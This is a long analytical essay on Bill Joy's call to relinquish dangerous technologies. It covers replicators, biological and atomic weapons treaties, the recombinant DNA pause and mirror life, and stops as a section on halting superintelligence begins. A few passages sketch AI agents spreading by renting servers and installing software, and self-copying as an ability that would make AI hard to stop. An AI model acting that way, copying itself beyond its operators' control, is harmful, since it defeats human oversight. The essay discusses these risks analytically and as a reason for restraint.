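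In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traces his unease to a 1998 meeting with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who gave him part of a forthcoming book. In it Joy read an argument that people would come to depend on machines so completely that turning them off "would amount to suicide". The passage turned out to be by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy thought Kaczynski criminally insane but could not dismiss the reasoning.

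### Why self-replication worried him more than bombs

Joy grouped genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics together because each might produce things that copy themselves. In genetics he feared a designed plague that killed selectively. In robotics he expected machines as intelligent as humans to be possible by 2030, and thought it a small step from there to robots that make evolved copies of themselves. Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of molecules. In *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler had imagined "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost anything, including more assemblers. He warned that artificial bacteria able to eat anything might out-compete real ones and turn the living world to dust within days, a scenario later called "grey goo".

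A bomb explodes once, but an escaped replicator keeps multiplying. Joy also thought that far more people could make a replicator than a bomb. A nuclear weapon requires rare materials and closely guarded information, and most twentieth-century biological and chemical weapons programmes were large. He expected the new technologies to require only knowledge, which anyone can copy, and he coined the phrase "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" for the result. Companies were developing all three technologies for profit, so the knowledge would spread.

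The two fears are connected because a small group that could not build a trillion weapons could still produce a trillion replicators if it can build one, since that takes only forty doublings. Replicating weapons would need no factory, which is the part of a weapons programme that inspectors can find most easily. The group would still have to build the first replicator. Joy expected the breakthrough to assemblers within about twenty years, but nobody has yet made one.

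Joy was much less worried about software. He wrote that runaway replication on a network was a nuisance that at worst disabled a machine or brought down a network service. Lanier took the brittleness of software as a reason not to expect runaway machines, but Joy, who had spent his career trying to make programs reliable, concluded from it that engineers who could barely get simple systems to work should not try to design a successor to humanity.

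### What he wanted to limit

Joy first considered two alternatives to giving up technologies. He rejected moving into space because it would leave most people behind. Drexler had suggested a shield of defensive nanomachines that would act as an immune system for the planet, but Joy objected that it might attack the living world it was meant to protect, as happens in autoimmune disease. He concluded that the only option left was relinquishment, which he defined as restricting the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

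If Joy is right that a design is all anyone needs to build these technologies, giving them up has to include giving up the knowledge. A government can let people read about bombs because it can restrict access to uranium. With no such material to restrict, it would have to enforce a ban on the product alone against everyone who had read the design.

Joy wrote of relinquishing "certain" technologies within the three fields but never listed them. He approved of golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, provided that its developers took care. He also said that people would have to agree on what they wanted before they could know what to give up. Critics who accused him of wanting to close down whole fields overstated his proposal, but he had not made its limits clear.

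He was more definite about the means:

- Inspectors would check laboratories and companies, and also activity online, on the model of arms control for biological weapons but on an unprecedented scale.
- Companies would have to open their work to scrutiny, in return for new protections for their intellectual property.
- Scientists and engineers would adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath.
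- They would report violations, even at high personal cost.

Joy's main precedent was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons. He admitted that inspection would reduce people's privacy somewhat and that they would resist it. He said the main technical problem was that inspectors would have to tell forbidden work from legitimate work, which is hard because military and commercial work overlap in these fields. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* called the scheme impractical. Joy himself told Markoff that he doubted anyone could rein in commercial development.

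### Would a ban drive the work underground?

Kurzweil agreed with Joy about the dangers and often defended him against people who thought them impossible. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) disputes only how much to give up. He argues that nanotechnology can't be cancelled like a single project, because it results from engineers in every industry making things smaller. If governments banned it, he expects that law-abiding researchers would stop while others continued in secret, without regulation or ethics, until only terrorists had the deadliest expertise. He adds that a country would commit "economic suicide" by giving up such technology.

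Joy's best answer is in his account of why the United States gave up biological weapons. Creating them would have taken enormous effort, but others could then have copied them easily. Suppose a weapon takes a thousand specialists ten years to invent, and five people a month to reproduce from the published design. If the specialists never start, the five have nothing to copy. In that case the danger comes from the well-funded, responsible laboratory, and terrorists would get the monopoly Kurzweil warns of only if they could do the original research themselves.

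This answer works when the dangerous knowledge has no other use, as when a laboratory declines to design a plague. But if someone can assemble the same knowledge from ordinary work in medicine and electronics, the expensive work gets done anyway, and a ban would have to stop all of it. Kurzweil is therefore persuasive about broad bans but much less so about narrow ones.

Ray Kurzweil, who criticized Joy's proposal, accepts narrow limits on technology himself, which he calls "fine-grained relinquishment". His examples include rules against physical devices that can replicate in a natural environment and against devices that carry their own instructions for replication. Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, proposed a "broadcast architecture" in which every device receives its instructions from a secure central server, so its operators can stop replication by ending the broadcast.

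Kurzweil also wanted regulators, defences tailored to each technology, and computer-assisted police surveillance, so fine-grained relinquishment would not obviously protect privacy better than Joy's version. An inspector looking for one forbidden design has to search the same laboratories as one enforcing a general ban, and needs a better understanding of the work done there.

### The victims of stopping

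The Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), by the philosopher Max More, calls relinquishment unworkable and unethical. More argues that six billion people will not all agree to forgo technologies that promise health, wealth and military advantage. Governments had failed to stop the spread even of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and fairly easy to detect. He expects persuasion to fail, and coercion to lead to authoritarian control without achieving its purpose. He considers a partial ban worse than none, because only responsible people would obey it. He concludes that open societies should speed up their work on these technologies and on defences against them.

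He also objects on ethical grounds that delaying these technologies kills people. Implants were already restoring hearing and sight, and he expected genetic engineering and nanotechnology to cure fatal diseases. He compares Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which believing in God requires little and may bring an infinite reward, so the stakes determine the conclusion.

We can write the disagreement as an inequality. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe if the work continues and *q* the chance if people relinquish it. Let *L* be the number of lives a catastrophe would cost, and *C* the number lost because useful inventions come late or never. Relinquishment saves lives on average if

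(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*.

With six billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves an expected 60 million lives. If the forgone medicine would have saved six million people a year, ten years of delay cancels that gain. Counting future generations makes *L* vastly larger and favours Joy. But More believes that *q* is at least as high as *p*. If he is right, the left side is zero or negative however many lives are at stake. The size of the catastrophe, on which Joy spends much of his essay, therefore supports relinquishment only if relinquishment lowers the risk.

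Joy has a good reply on *C*. He described his main worry about genetic engineering as a narrow one, that it would give someone the power to create a plague, and giving up that power would take very little away from patients. On *q*, he could say that giving up a technology does not always leave responsible people less able to defend themselves. Having a plague of your own does not protect you from someone else's, and he reports that the United States judged itself safer without biological weapons. More's objection is stronger where defenders can learn to protect people only by studying the dangerous thing itself.

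More adds that he might not favour relinquishment even if it improved the odds of survival, because he finds mere survival inadequate. This is the weakest part of his case, because although people may risk their own lives for knowledge, most of those who would die never agreed to the risk.

Joy later moved some way towards his critics. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote him as saying in late 2003 that the technologies would not stop themselves, so the "good guys" needed a head start. They present this as an admission of defeat. Joy does concede that the technologies are coming, but restraint can also give the "good guys" a head start if it slows down the wrong people.

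### The brakes that Joy left out

John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought Joy had left society out of his forecast. *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000) recalls that futurists of the 1950s promised a nuclear power plant in every home. Protesters, regulators, treaties and the worried neighbours of Chernobyl and Three Mile Island drastically slowed the growth of nuclear power. Their longer reply, *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), adds that as late as 1974 experts forecast some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, when there were actually about 100.

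Genetically modified food met similar resistance. The company Aventis earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified maize called StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when the maize turned up in other crops. Brown and Duguid say that warnings like Joy's also help restrain technology, because a society that takes a prediction of disaster seriously may prevent the disaster.

These restraints work on products that need customers, building sites or licences. Shoppers can refuse to buy genetically modified maize, and a reactor is too big to hide. But a few people making a pathogen in a private laboratory need nobody's approval, and Joy feared such people. Institutions can also push a technology forward. According to Joy, the Manhattan Project continued largely through its own momentum after the defeat of Germany, which had been its original purpose.

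Brown and Duguid are a little unfair to Joy when they describe his remedy as principled individuals refusing to do dangerous work. He also proposed inspections and international agreements, which are institutions. Brown and Duguid themselves call for radically new institutions, developed with as much energy as people put into technology, so the two sides differ less than their tone suggests.

Brown and Duguid are right that exaggeration does harm. In 1798 the economist Thomas Malthus argued that population would outgrow food. By his figures, population would grow 256-fold by 2000 and food production only ninefold. Population actually grew about sixfold and food production kept pace, but by then his argument had helped justify the harsh British Poor Laws. Brown and Duguid fear that people who overestimate technological threats will similarly treat civil liberties as a luxury.

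Brown and Duguid's reassurances about machines are now outdated. They wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from building a machine with the learning ability or common sense of a five-year-old, and that artificial life would remain a metaphor at least until it could do things like enter a debate or design a lab. Language models now converse fluently, and in Anthropic's study of weak supervisors, a group of them designed all the experiments. This doesn't undermine Brown and Duguid's argument about institutions, but the institutions have less time than they supposed.

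### Are computer viruses a reassuring precedent?

Kurzweil offers computer viruses as a test case. People once feared that self-replicating programs would destroy the networks they ran on, but defences developed and have been "largely effective". He puts the damage at well under 0.1 per cent of the benefit of computers and networks, but does not say how he arrived at the figure.

Brown and Duguid explain better why this worked. They note that a user can disconnect a machine or shut it down, and that the network that carries the virus also carries the fix and helps investigators trace the source. We can add that a technician can clean an infected computer and restore its files.

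Little of this applies to a replicator that kills. Nobody can restore a dead patient from a backup or download a vaccine, which someone has to develop, test, manufacture and inject. Brown and Duguid acknowledge that a threat to computer networks is not a threat to human existence. Kurzweil answers that because computer viruses rarely kill anyone, many people release them and the authorities stay fairly relaxed. He argues that fewer people would release something deadly, and that the response would be far more intense.

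That is plausible, but the strength of the argument depends on how often people would try to release a deadly replicator and how reliably defences would stop them, neither of which can be inferred from the history of computer viruses. If people release 10,000 computer viruses a year and defenders stop 99.9 per cent, ten get through, and the damage is tolerable. If there are only ten attempts ever to release a deadly replicator, the same defences leave a 1 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. Defences that stop 99 per cent leave a chance of almost 10 per cent. Kurzweil may be right that attempts would be rare and defences good, but defenders could not spend decades learning from minor failures, as they did with computer viruses.

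*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) estimates how much time defenders would have against grey goo. By its estimate, a minimal replicator would contain about 70 million atoms and take about 100 seconds to copy itself. If nothing else slowed it down, its descendants could consume the living world in about two hours. Spreading on the wind from a single point would take most of a month, but a million release points would cut that to 40 minutes.

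Heat is a stricter limit. Turning living matter into machinery uses a great deal of energy, most of which is released as heat. Freitas calculates that replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need about 20 months to finish. Faster ones would produce heat more quickly and be detected sooner. He concludes that vigilant monitoring could detect every scenario he examined early enough for a response. This is reassuring about grey goo, provided that someone is monitoring and has a response ready, but it does not help with a plague or a computer worm, because neither would noticeably warm the planet.

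The comparison with viruses also weakens if the replicators can adapt without a programmer rewriting them, as AI agents might. Brown and Duguid make the hopeful point that replicators depend on their surroundings, and Merkle expects artificial ones to be too fragile to survive outside carefully controlled conditions. But a software replicator's surroundings are the ordinary internet, which people keep running for their own purposes. One user can disconnect easily, but a whole society that had to disconnect would face the dependence that Kaczynski's passage described.

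### Giving up only the dangerous designs

Some nanotechnologists had begun to draft narrower rules before Joy's essay appeared. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, held a workshop on the subject in Monterey in February 1999. In the 2004 version of its guidelines, the Foresight Institute asks developers to do the following:

- Manufacture without self-replicating machines.
- Build such machines, if at all, only in approved and controlled circumstances.
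- Make them depend on a material, an energy source or information that exists only where people deliberately supply it, so they cannot replicate in nature.
- Make them incapable of evolving.

Under the last rule, the machine stores and copies its instructions in an encoded form, chosen so that any copying error turns the decoded instructions into gibberish. Schulte found that ordinary programs survive many random edits, but here almost every error would be fatal, so natural selection would have no working variants to act on. The method guards only against accidents, because a person who wants to alter the design can encode the new version correctly, and so could a machine clever enough to revise its own instructions.

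The guidelines are voluntary, and developers score their own compliance from 0 to 5 on each point. According to *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006), Joy took part in a discussion of them in May 2000 and suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. Insurers would then have a financial reason to check on developers, which no one has under the guidelines alone. But insurance suits ordinary accidents better than extreme ones. A footnote in Joy's essay cites the argument that no developer could cover the cost of destroying the biosphere.

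Jacobstein warns that a ban that is 99.99 per cent effective still leaves the 0.01 per cent who ignore it. That is true, but it is an odd argument for voluntary rules, because people willing to defy a treaty are unlikely to be deterred by a scorecard.

Freitas proposed something stricter in his April 2000 paper, an immediate international moratorium on artificial-life experiments "implemented as nonbiological hardware". By artificial life he meant replicators that forage for themselves. As Freitas and Merkle quote the proposal, it exempts biological organisms, which existing guidelines covered, and software simulations, which he considered essential preparation. Tierra and Avida could therefore have continued. The moratorium also does not seem to cover a worm loose on real computers, which is not a simulation but is not hardware either.

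The exemption for simulations is consistent with a ban on building things, but it doesn't address Joy's concern about knowledge. Freitas himself wrote that a replicator able to consume the living world might result from deliberate artificial-life experiments that used genetic algorithms, a form of artificial selection in software. Researchers could presumably evolve a design in a simulation without breaking the moratorium, and the finished design would be the kind of knowledge Joy wanted nobody to pursue.

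### A factory instead of a replicator

In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that useful nanotechnology manufacturing would not need self-replicating assemblers. Early writers on nanotechnology had assumed it would, because a molecular machine handles so little material that only enormous numbers could make anything large, and self-copying seemed the way to get them. According to the Foresight Institute's summary of the paper, such assemblers would be needlessly complicated and inefficient, and it is simpler to fix many specialised tools in place inside a factory.

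Small machines in such a factory make small parts, and others join them into larger ones. If each stage joined eight cubes into one twice as wide, twenty stages would turn blocks a ten-thousandth of a millimetre across into blocks about 10 centimetres across. Production can still grow exponentially, because tools can make more tools, as they always have. But no single machine contains everything needed to copy itself, and one that came loose would be inert.

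Drexler and Phoenix said that governments can and should prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine. Their paper makes this demand much easier to meet. If a technology is worth *v* to its users and the best permitted alternative is worth *s*, they lose *v* − *s* by giving it up. With no alternative, they lose all of *v*. If the alternative is nearly as good, they lose little, and if it is better, they will switch voluntarily.

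A good substitute for replicators also weakens several objections to Joy. A country that uses factories instead does not commit economic suicide. The patients in More's objection still get their treatment, and Freitas and Merkle expect medical devices built in a controlled setting to be simpler, smaller and more efficient than ones that also have to copy themselves. Inspectors can also more easily tell forbidden work from legitimate work, which was a difficulty for Joy, because if no legitimate manufacturer needs a replicator, finding one is evidence of a violation.

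A safer substitute would not satisfy someone who hopes to cause havoc, because uncontrolled spread is what attracts them. The number of computer viruses suggests that such people are not rare. Factories could also produce large quantities of cheap weapons, and Drexler and Phoenix thought an arms race was a more serious problem than runaway replication.

Most software does not need to spread itself, because people already install the programs they want. A ban on programs that spread without permission would therefore deprive legitimate users of almost nothing. An AI agent does not need to copy itself either, because its operator can start another copy when there is more work. But the skills that would let it spread, such as renting servers and installing software, are also part of what makes it useful, and they have no obvious substitute.

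## Has any dangerous technology been given up before?

Joy's main precedent for relinquishment was the American decision to abandon biological weapons. Max More cited the spread of nuclear weapons as evidence that restraint fails. Both cases are less clear than Joy and More suggested, partly because "giving up" a technology can mean several things. People may delay work on it and later resume, restrict the work to certain places or conditions, or abandon it permanently. A successful delay is weak evidence that permanent abandonment is possible, so whether these cases support a treaty on AI depends partly on which of the three happened.

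### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one species to DNA from another. They usually put the result, known as recombinant DNA, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that copies the foreign DNA as it multiplies. Some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, so a harmful gene might have spread widely.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), a letter to the journal *Science*, eleven American biologists asked researchers worldwide to join them in deferring two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They asked only for care in experiments with other animal DNA. They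 admitted that they were judging potential risks from few data, and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place. Several of them were doing such research themselves.

Many scientists protested the pause, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them observed it. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this can only mean that no violation came to light. Full compliance is still plausible, because the pause required little sacrifice. Few laboratories could do the work, and a scientist gains nothing from a discovery that no journal will print. The letter also called for an international meeting early the next year, so anyone who complied expected to lose only months of work.

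About 150 scientists attended the meeting, held in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* records that they agreed most of the work should proceed if the safeguards matched the estimated risk. They defined four levels of containment. At the lowest, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat, drink or smoke at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind air locks, at reduced air pressure, and showered before leaving. At the higher levels they also had to use bacteria and carrier DNA that could hardly multiply outside a laboratory. The participants expected this to make the experiments many orders of magnitude safer. They continued to defer a few experiments, including the cloning of toxin genes and of DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

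The pause lasted seven months and ended with restrictions. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. The biologists had found a way to do nearly everything they wanted more safely, which is a real achievement, but nobody had to give up recombinant DNA.

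### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force a month after Asilomar, was meant to be permanent. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Countries that join promise never to develop, make or stockpile such weapons, though they may keep small amounts of dangerous microbes for purposes such as vaccine research. The convention does not provide for routine inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

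The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials doubted this explanation but could not disprove it from outside the country. Firm evidence of the weapons programme came only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, seventeen years after the convention took effect. Think Global Health notes that South Africa also pursued biological weapons in secret during the 1980s.

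The equipment that grows microbes for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. Joy foresaw this difficulty for the inspectors he proposed. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the talks failed in 2001.

Joy's precedent therefore supports part of what he wanted. The United States gave up weapons it already had, though it lost little military strength by doing so because it kept its nuclear arsenal. Its example did not persuade the Soviet Union, its main rival, to do the same. Soviet scientists who later described their country's programme said that their superiors assumed the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections the Americans had no good way to show otherwise. Most members may well have kept their promise, but the Soviet case is a reason for doubt, because a programme with tens of thousands of staff stayed hidden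 for so long.

### The Baruch Plan

Physicists tried to hold back atomic weapons before anyone had built one. Time's *DOOMSDAY*, an article on the recombinant DNA debate, says that in 1939 a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data so that Germany could not use it. A leading French group published anyway. American journals began withholding papers in 1940, but the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed their absence and inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb.

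In 1946, after the bomb had been used, the American government proposed international control of atomic energy. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had recommended that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could produce material for bombs. Inspectors cannot easily tell whether a country with a reactor intends to make weapons, but if countries are forbidden to own reactors, inspectors only have to find one to establish a violation. Drexler and Phoenix's proposal to replace replicators with factories would make inspection easier in the same way.

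Bernard Baruch, a financier representing President Truman, presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added penalties for violators that no country could veto. The United States would dispose of its bombs once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would ban and destroy the weapons first and discuss inspection afterwards.

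Each order would have left one side exposed. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its work while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. At the end of the year the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

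We cannot tell from this whether a better offer would have worked, because Stalin already had a bomb programme and spies inside the American one, and may have wanted a bomb whatever the terms. More was only partly right about what came later. Governments failed to abandon nuclear weapons, but they restricted them more successfully than many people had expected. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Only nine have them now, after decades of treaties, inspections and American protection of allies, and South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built.

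### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins mainly from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Nobody has made one. Mirror bacteria are the closest parallel to the machines that worried Joy, because they would replicate themselves and people are trying to prevent them before they exist.

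Mirror life once seemed attractive because it would be so different from ordinary life. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes how George Church and Ed Regis, in their book *Regenesis*, imagined a separate industrial biology that other organisms could not infect and that would not affect them. In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that the same difference makes it dangerous. Viruses and amoebae keep ordinary bacteria in check, and immune systems clear them from the body, but all three rely on molecules that fit together. They might not recognise a mirror bacterium, which could then spread through soil and water and cause fatal infections in many species. The paper's 38 authors included Church and others who had spent years working towards mirror life.

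In February 2025 a second meeting at Asilomar discussed the danger. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers then signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Formally, this is an indefinite delay that new evidence could end. Two scientists who co-wrote the *Science* paper said in Think Global Health that, to the best of their knowledge, all research aimed at mirror bacteria had stopped. In July 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) also reported no known group working on it, although the European Union, the United States and China had all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019.

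Institutions have begun to follow the scientists. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's March 2026 brief, *Mirror Life*, calls for a global forum to agree on "red lines" well before anyone can make a mirror organism. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, UNESCO's bioethics committee has joined the call for a worldwide moratorium, but no binding global ban exists.

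The most concrete step so far is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, which bars federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms. Researchers who apply for funding must state in writing whether their project falls under the policy's definition of dangerous work. Each year a review body may audit up to a quarter of the projects declared to fall outside it, and scientists who fail to report such work can lose federal funding for up to five years. But stopping privately funded work would take further legislation. The policy also generally permits purely computational research, including the design of new organisms, a gap it shares with Freitas's proposed moratorium on hardware replicators.

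### Do scientists agree about mirror life?

Outside Japan, most published opinion on mirror life favours a halt. *Mirror life at the crossroads* (Fujiwara, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) describes two Japanese meetings where opinion was different. Yoshihiro Shimizu, who developed a widely used mixture of purified parts that makes proteins outside a cell, said that he had considered mirror life one of the goals of his field. He thought the research should proceed if containment could guarantee safety. At the first meeting, a majority saw no problem in creating mirror entities that people could control, such as fragile artificial cells. Most of the researchers also resisted red lines when they imagined their own work crossing one. The claim that nobody still has mirror life as a long-term goal now looks too strong.

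The disagreement about danger is partly about whether a mirror bacterium would meet the condition for spread, *b*/*d* > 1. Adamala and colleagues expect it to have a low death rate because few predators could eat it. Chikara Furusawa, who studies the evolution of microbes, pointed out that its birth rate might also be low, because it could use few of the nutrients around it. It also couldn't pick up genes from ordinary bacteria. If it lacked the genes to make certain compounds, such as the amino acid tryptophan, he estimated that it would probably die out before it evolved them. This is a good reason to doubt that every mirror bacterium would spread, but it is less reassuring about one whose designer had included the missing genes.

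Designers could also build in weaknesses, as the Asilomar biologists did with *E. coli* and the Foresight guidelines recommend for nanomachines. A mirror bacterium could be designed to need a nutrient that exists only in the laboratory. The Think Global Health article accepts that this could prevent accidents, but warns that once anyone can build a mirror bacterium, a person with moderate training in molecular biology could remove the safeguard.

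Some of those at the Japanese meetings wanted experiments to settle the question. That was reasonable in 1975, because scientists could start with low-risk experiments and adjust the rules as they learned. With mirror life, the experiment that settles the question may itself cause the accident. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) therefore treat countermeasures as a limited fallback. According to Homeland Security Newswire's summary, they argue that defence might become impossible as soon as the first mirror organism is successfully created, and that there are few reliable warning signs before then. They want the United States to work with China in particular, because a ban among allies alone could provoke a race. Researchers can still learn something safely by testing how immune systems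 respond to mirror molecules, which cannot multiply.

Detection is poor too. British experts noted at a government meeting in January 2025 that existing health surveillance could not detect mirror life, because it recognises only molecules of the natural handedness. In *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards*, MacKenzie, Black and Pal (2026) propose fluorescent dyes whose light would twist one way when bound to ordinary DNA and the other way when bound to mirror DNA. Laboratories have cameras that can read such light, but the test itself is still only a proposal.

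Banning mirror organisms would sacrifice few benefits if mirror molecules remained available. Etelcalcetide, a drug for dialysis patients, consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids, and chemists can make such molecules without any organism. Wataru Aoki, a biotechnologist, argued at the Japanese meetings that mirror life would speed up the search for drugs and materials. Others replied that a cell-free mirror system might provide many of the same benefits. But that system is also a step towards a mirror cell, so regulators would still have to decide how much of this work to allow. Daisuke Kiga, a synthetic biologist, suggested controlling the synthesis of mirror genes that could turn a fragile cell into a robust organism, since suppliers already screen orders for ordinary genes.

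Restraint has been easy so far partly because nobody has been able to build a mirror bacterium, and it is uncertain how long that will remain true. RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (November 2026) still gives the common estimate of 10 to 30 years, although a leading scientist at one of the Japanese meetings thought that even 100 years might not be enough. The Straits Times reports that earlier in 2026, researchers in Minnesota assembled a synthetic cell of ordinary handedness that copied its own genome, grew and divided for a few generations.

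### What the cases have in common

The table describes each case at the time when people were deciding what to do.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Biological weapons, 1972 | Atomic weapons, 1946 | Mirror life, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable actors | A small number of laboratories | Several states | One state, with another three years behind | None yet |
| Visibility of the work | High, because scientists publish | Low, because vaccine plants look similar | High for mines and large plants, lower for bombs | High for published research, low for a finished organism |
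| Near-term benefit | Large, for science | Small for a state with nuclear weapons | Large, for military power | Small by most accounts |
| Substitute | Weakened bacteria | Other weapons | None of equal power | Mirror molecules made without an organism |
| Means of checking | Colleagues and journals | Complaints, but no inspections | International ownership and inspection, never set up | Conditions on funding in some countries |
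| Outcome | Seven-month delay, then restriction | Some states stopped and others continued in secret | No agreement | Nobody has built it |

The 1946 negotiations over atomic weapons failed even though only one country had the bomb, so having few capable actors was not enough to secure an agreement. Inspections were not always necessary, since scientists kept to the 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments without them, but that pause was short and required little sacrifice.

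The most suggestive difference is what people stood to lose. The biologists soon had a safer way to do the same research, and the United States still had nuclear weapons when it gave up biological ones. In 1946 neither side had anything to replace the bomb. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that mirror bacteria compare favourably with nuclear weapons in this respect, because most experts see little benefit in them and the warning came before anyone had made them. A substitute may make restraint easier, but it may not persuade a suspicious government. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, yet it expanded its biological weapons programme.

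With four cases and five features, many explanations of the outcomes fit equally well. The participants' motives, the state of the Cold War and luck also varied, and one of the four outcomes is not yet known. The cases show that scientists can agree to stop for a while, and that a state can hide a large violation of a ban that nobody inspects. We can't estimate from so few cases how often a future ban would succeed.

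### Will someone eventually build it anyway?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture" gives a general reason for pessimism about giving up dangerous technologies. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he suggests that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. He accepts that the conjecture would be false if people kept developing other technologies but never developed a possible one that an important capability depended on.

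Bostrom's conjecture sets no date, so a delay of seven months or even a century is consistent with it. It also concerns capabilities rather than particular designs. If factories full of fixed tools can make whatever self-replicating assemblers could make, people might have the benefits of nanotechnology without ever building an assembler. Giving up a dangerous design would then not contradict the conjecture. The conjecture is a much greater obstacle to giving up a technology when the capability someone wants is itself dangerous, such as the power to destroy a city.

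If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that someone builds a forbidden technology, the chance that nobody has built it after a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and after 500 years it is less than 1 per cent. If the annual chance starts at 1 per cent but halves every ten years, the chance that anyone ever builds it is only about 14 per cent. A ban can therefore last indefinitely, but only if the temptation or the ability to break it keeps shrinking fast enough. With mirror life, the ability is growing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that continued progress could lower the cost and increase the number of people who might try.

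The atomic bomb and recombinant DNA fit the conjecture, because people developed both. Biological weapons do not test it well, because the conjecture is only about whether people obtain a capability, and several countries had these weapons before the ban. Mirror life is too recent to count for or against it.

Human cloning is a better candidate for an exception. Fujiwara and colleagues report that participants at the first Japanese meeting named it as a rare case of an international ban that had held. However, the United Nations has only a non-binding declaration from 2005, and the enforceable bans are national. Still, thirty years after the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep, nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. The participants thought this was partly because cloning people offered little benefit to weigh against the ethical objections. Researchers can also make tissue that matches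 a patient without cloning a person. But thirty years is a short time for testing a conjecture about what will happen eventually.

The historical record probably understates how often restraint has worked. A technology that a few researchers quietly decide not to pursue may leave none of the products, victims and archives that a developed one does, so historians will not count it as a success. Suppose people had tried to hold back 20 technologies and succeeded with 10, but we knew of nine of the failures and only two of the successes. Restraint would appear to have worked in two of 11 cases, or 18 per cent, when the true figure was half.

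The record can also overstate how often dangerous technologies have been given up. Some apparent successes involve technologies that nobody could have built or nobody wanted, and others may involve violations that have not yet been discovered. In 1985 an observer could reasonably have listed the Soviet Union among the countries that had given up biological weapons, although it was secretly still developing them.

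## Should advanced AI be given up, wholly or in part?

Hardly anyone in the present debate wants to give up AI entirely. The dispute is mostly about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task, and about a few abilities, such as self-copying, that could make lesser systems hard to stop. Some people want to halt all work towards superintelligence. Others would ban only the dangerous abilities, slow the field down, or leave it alone.

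### A halt to superintelligence

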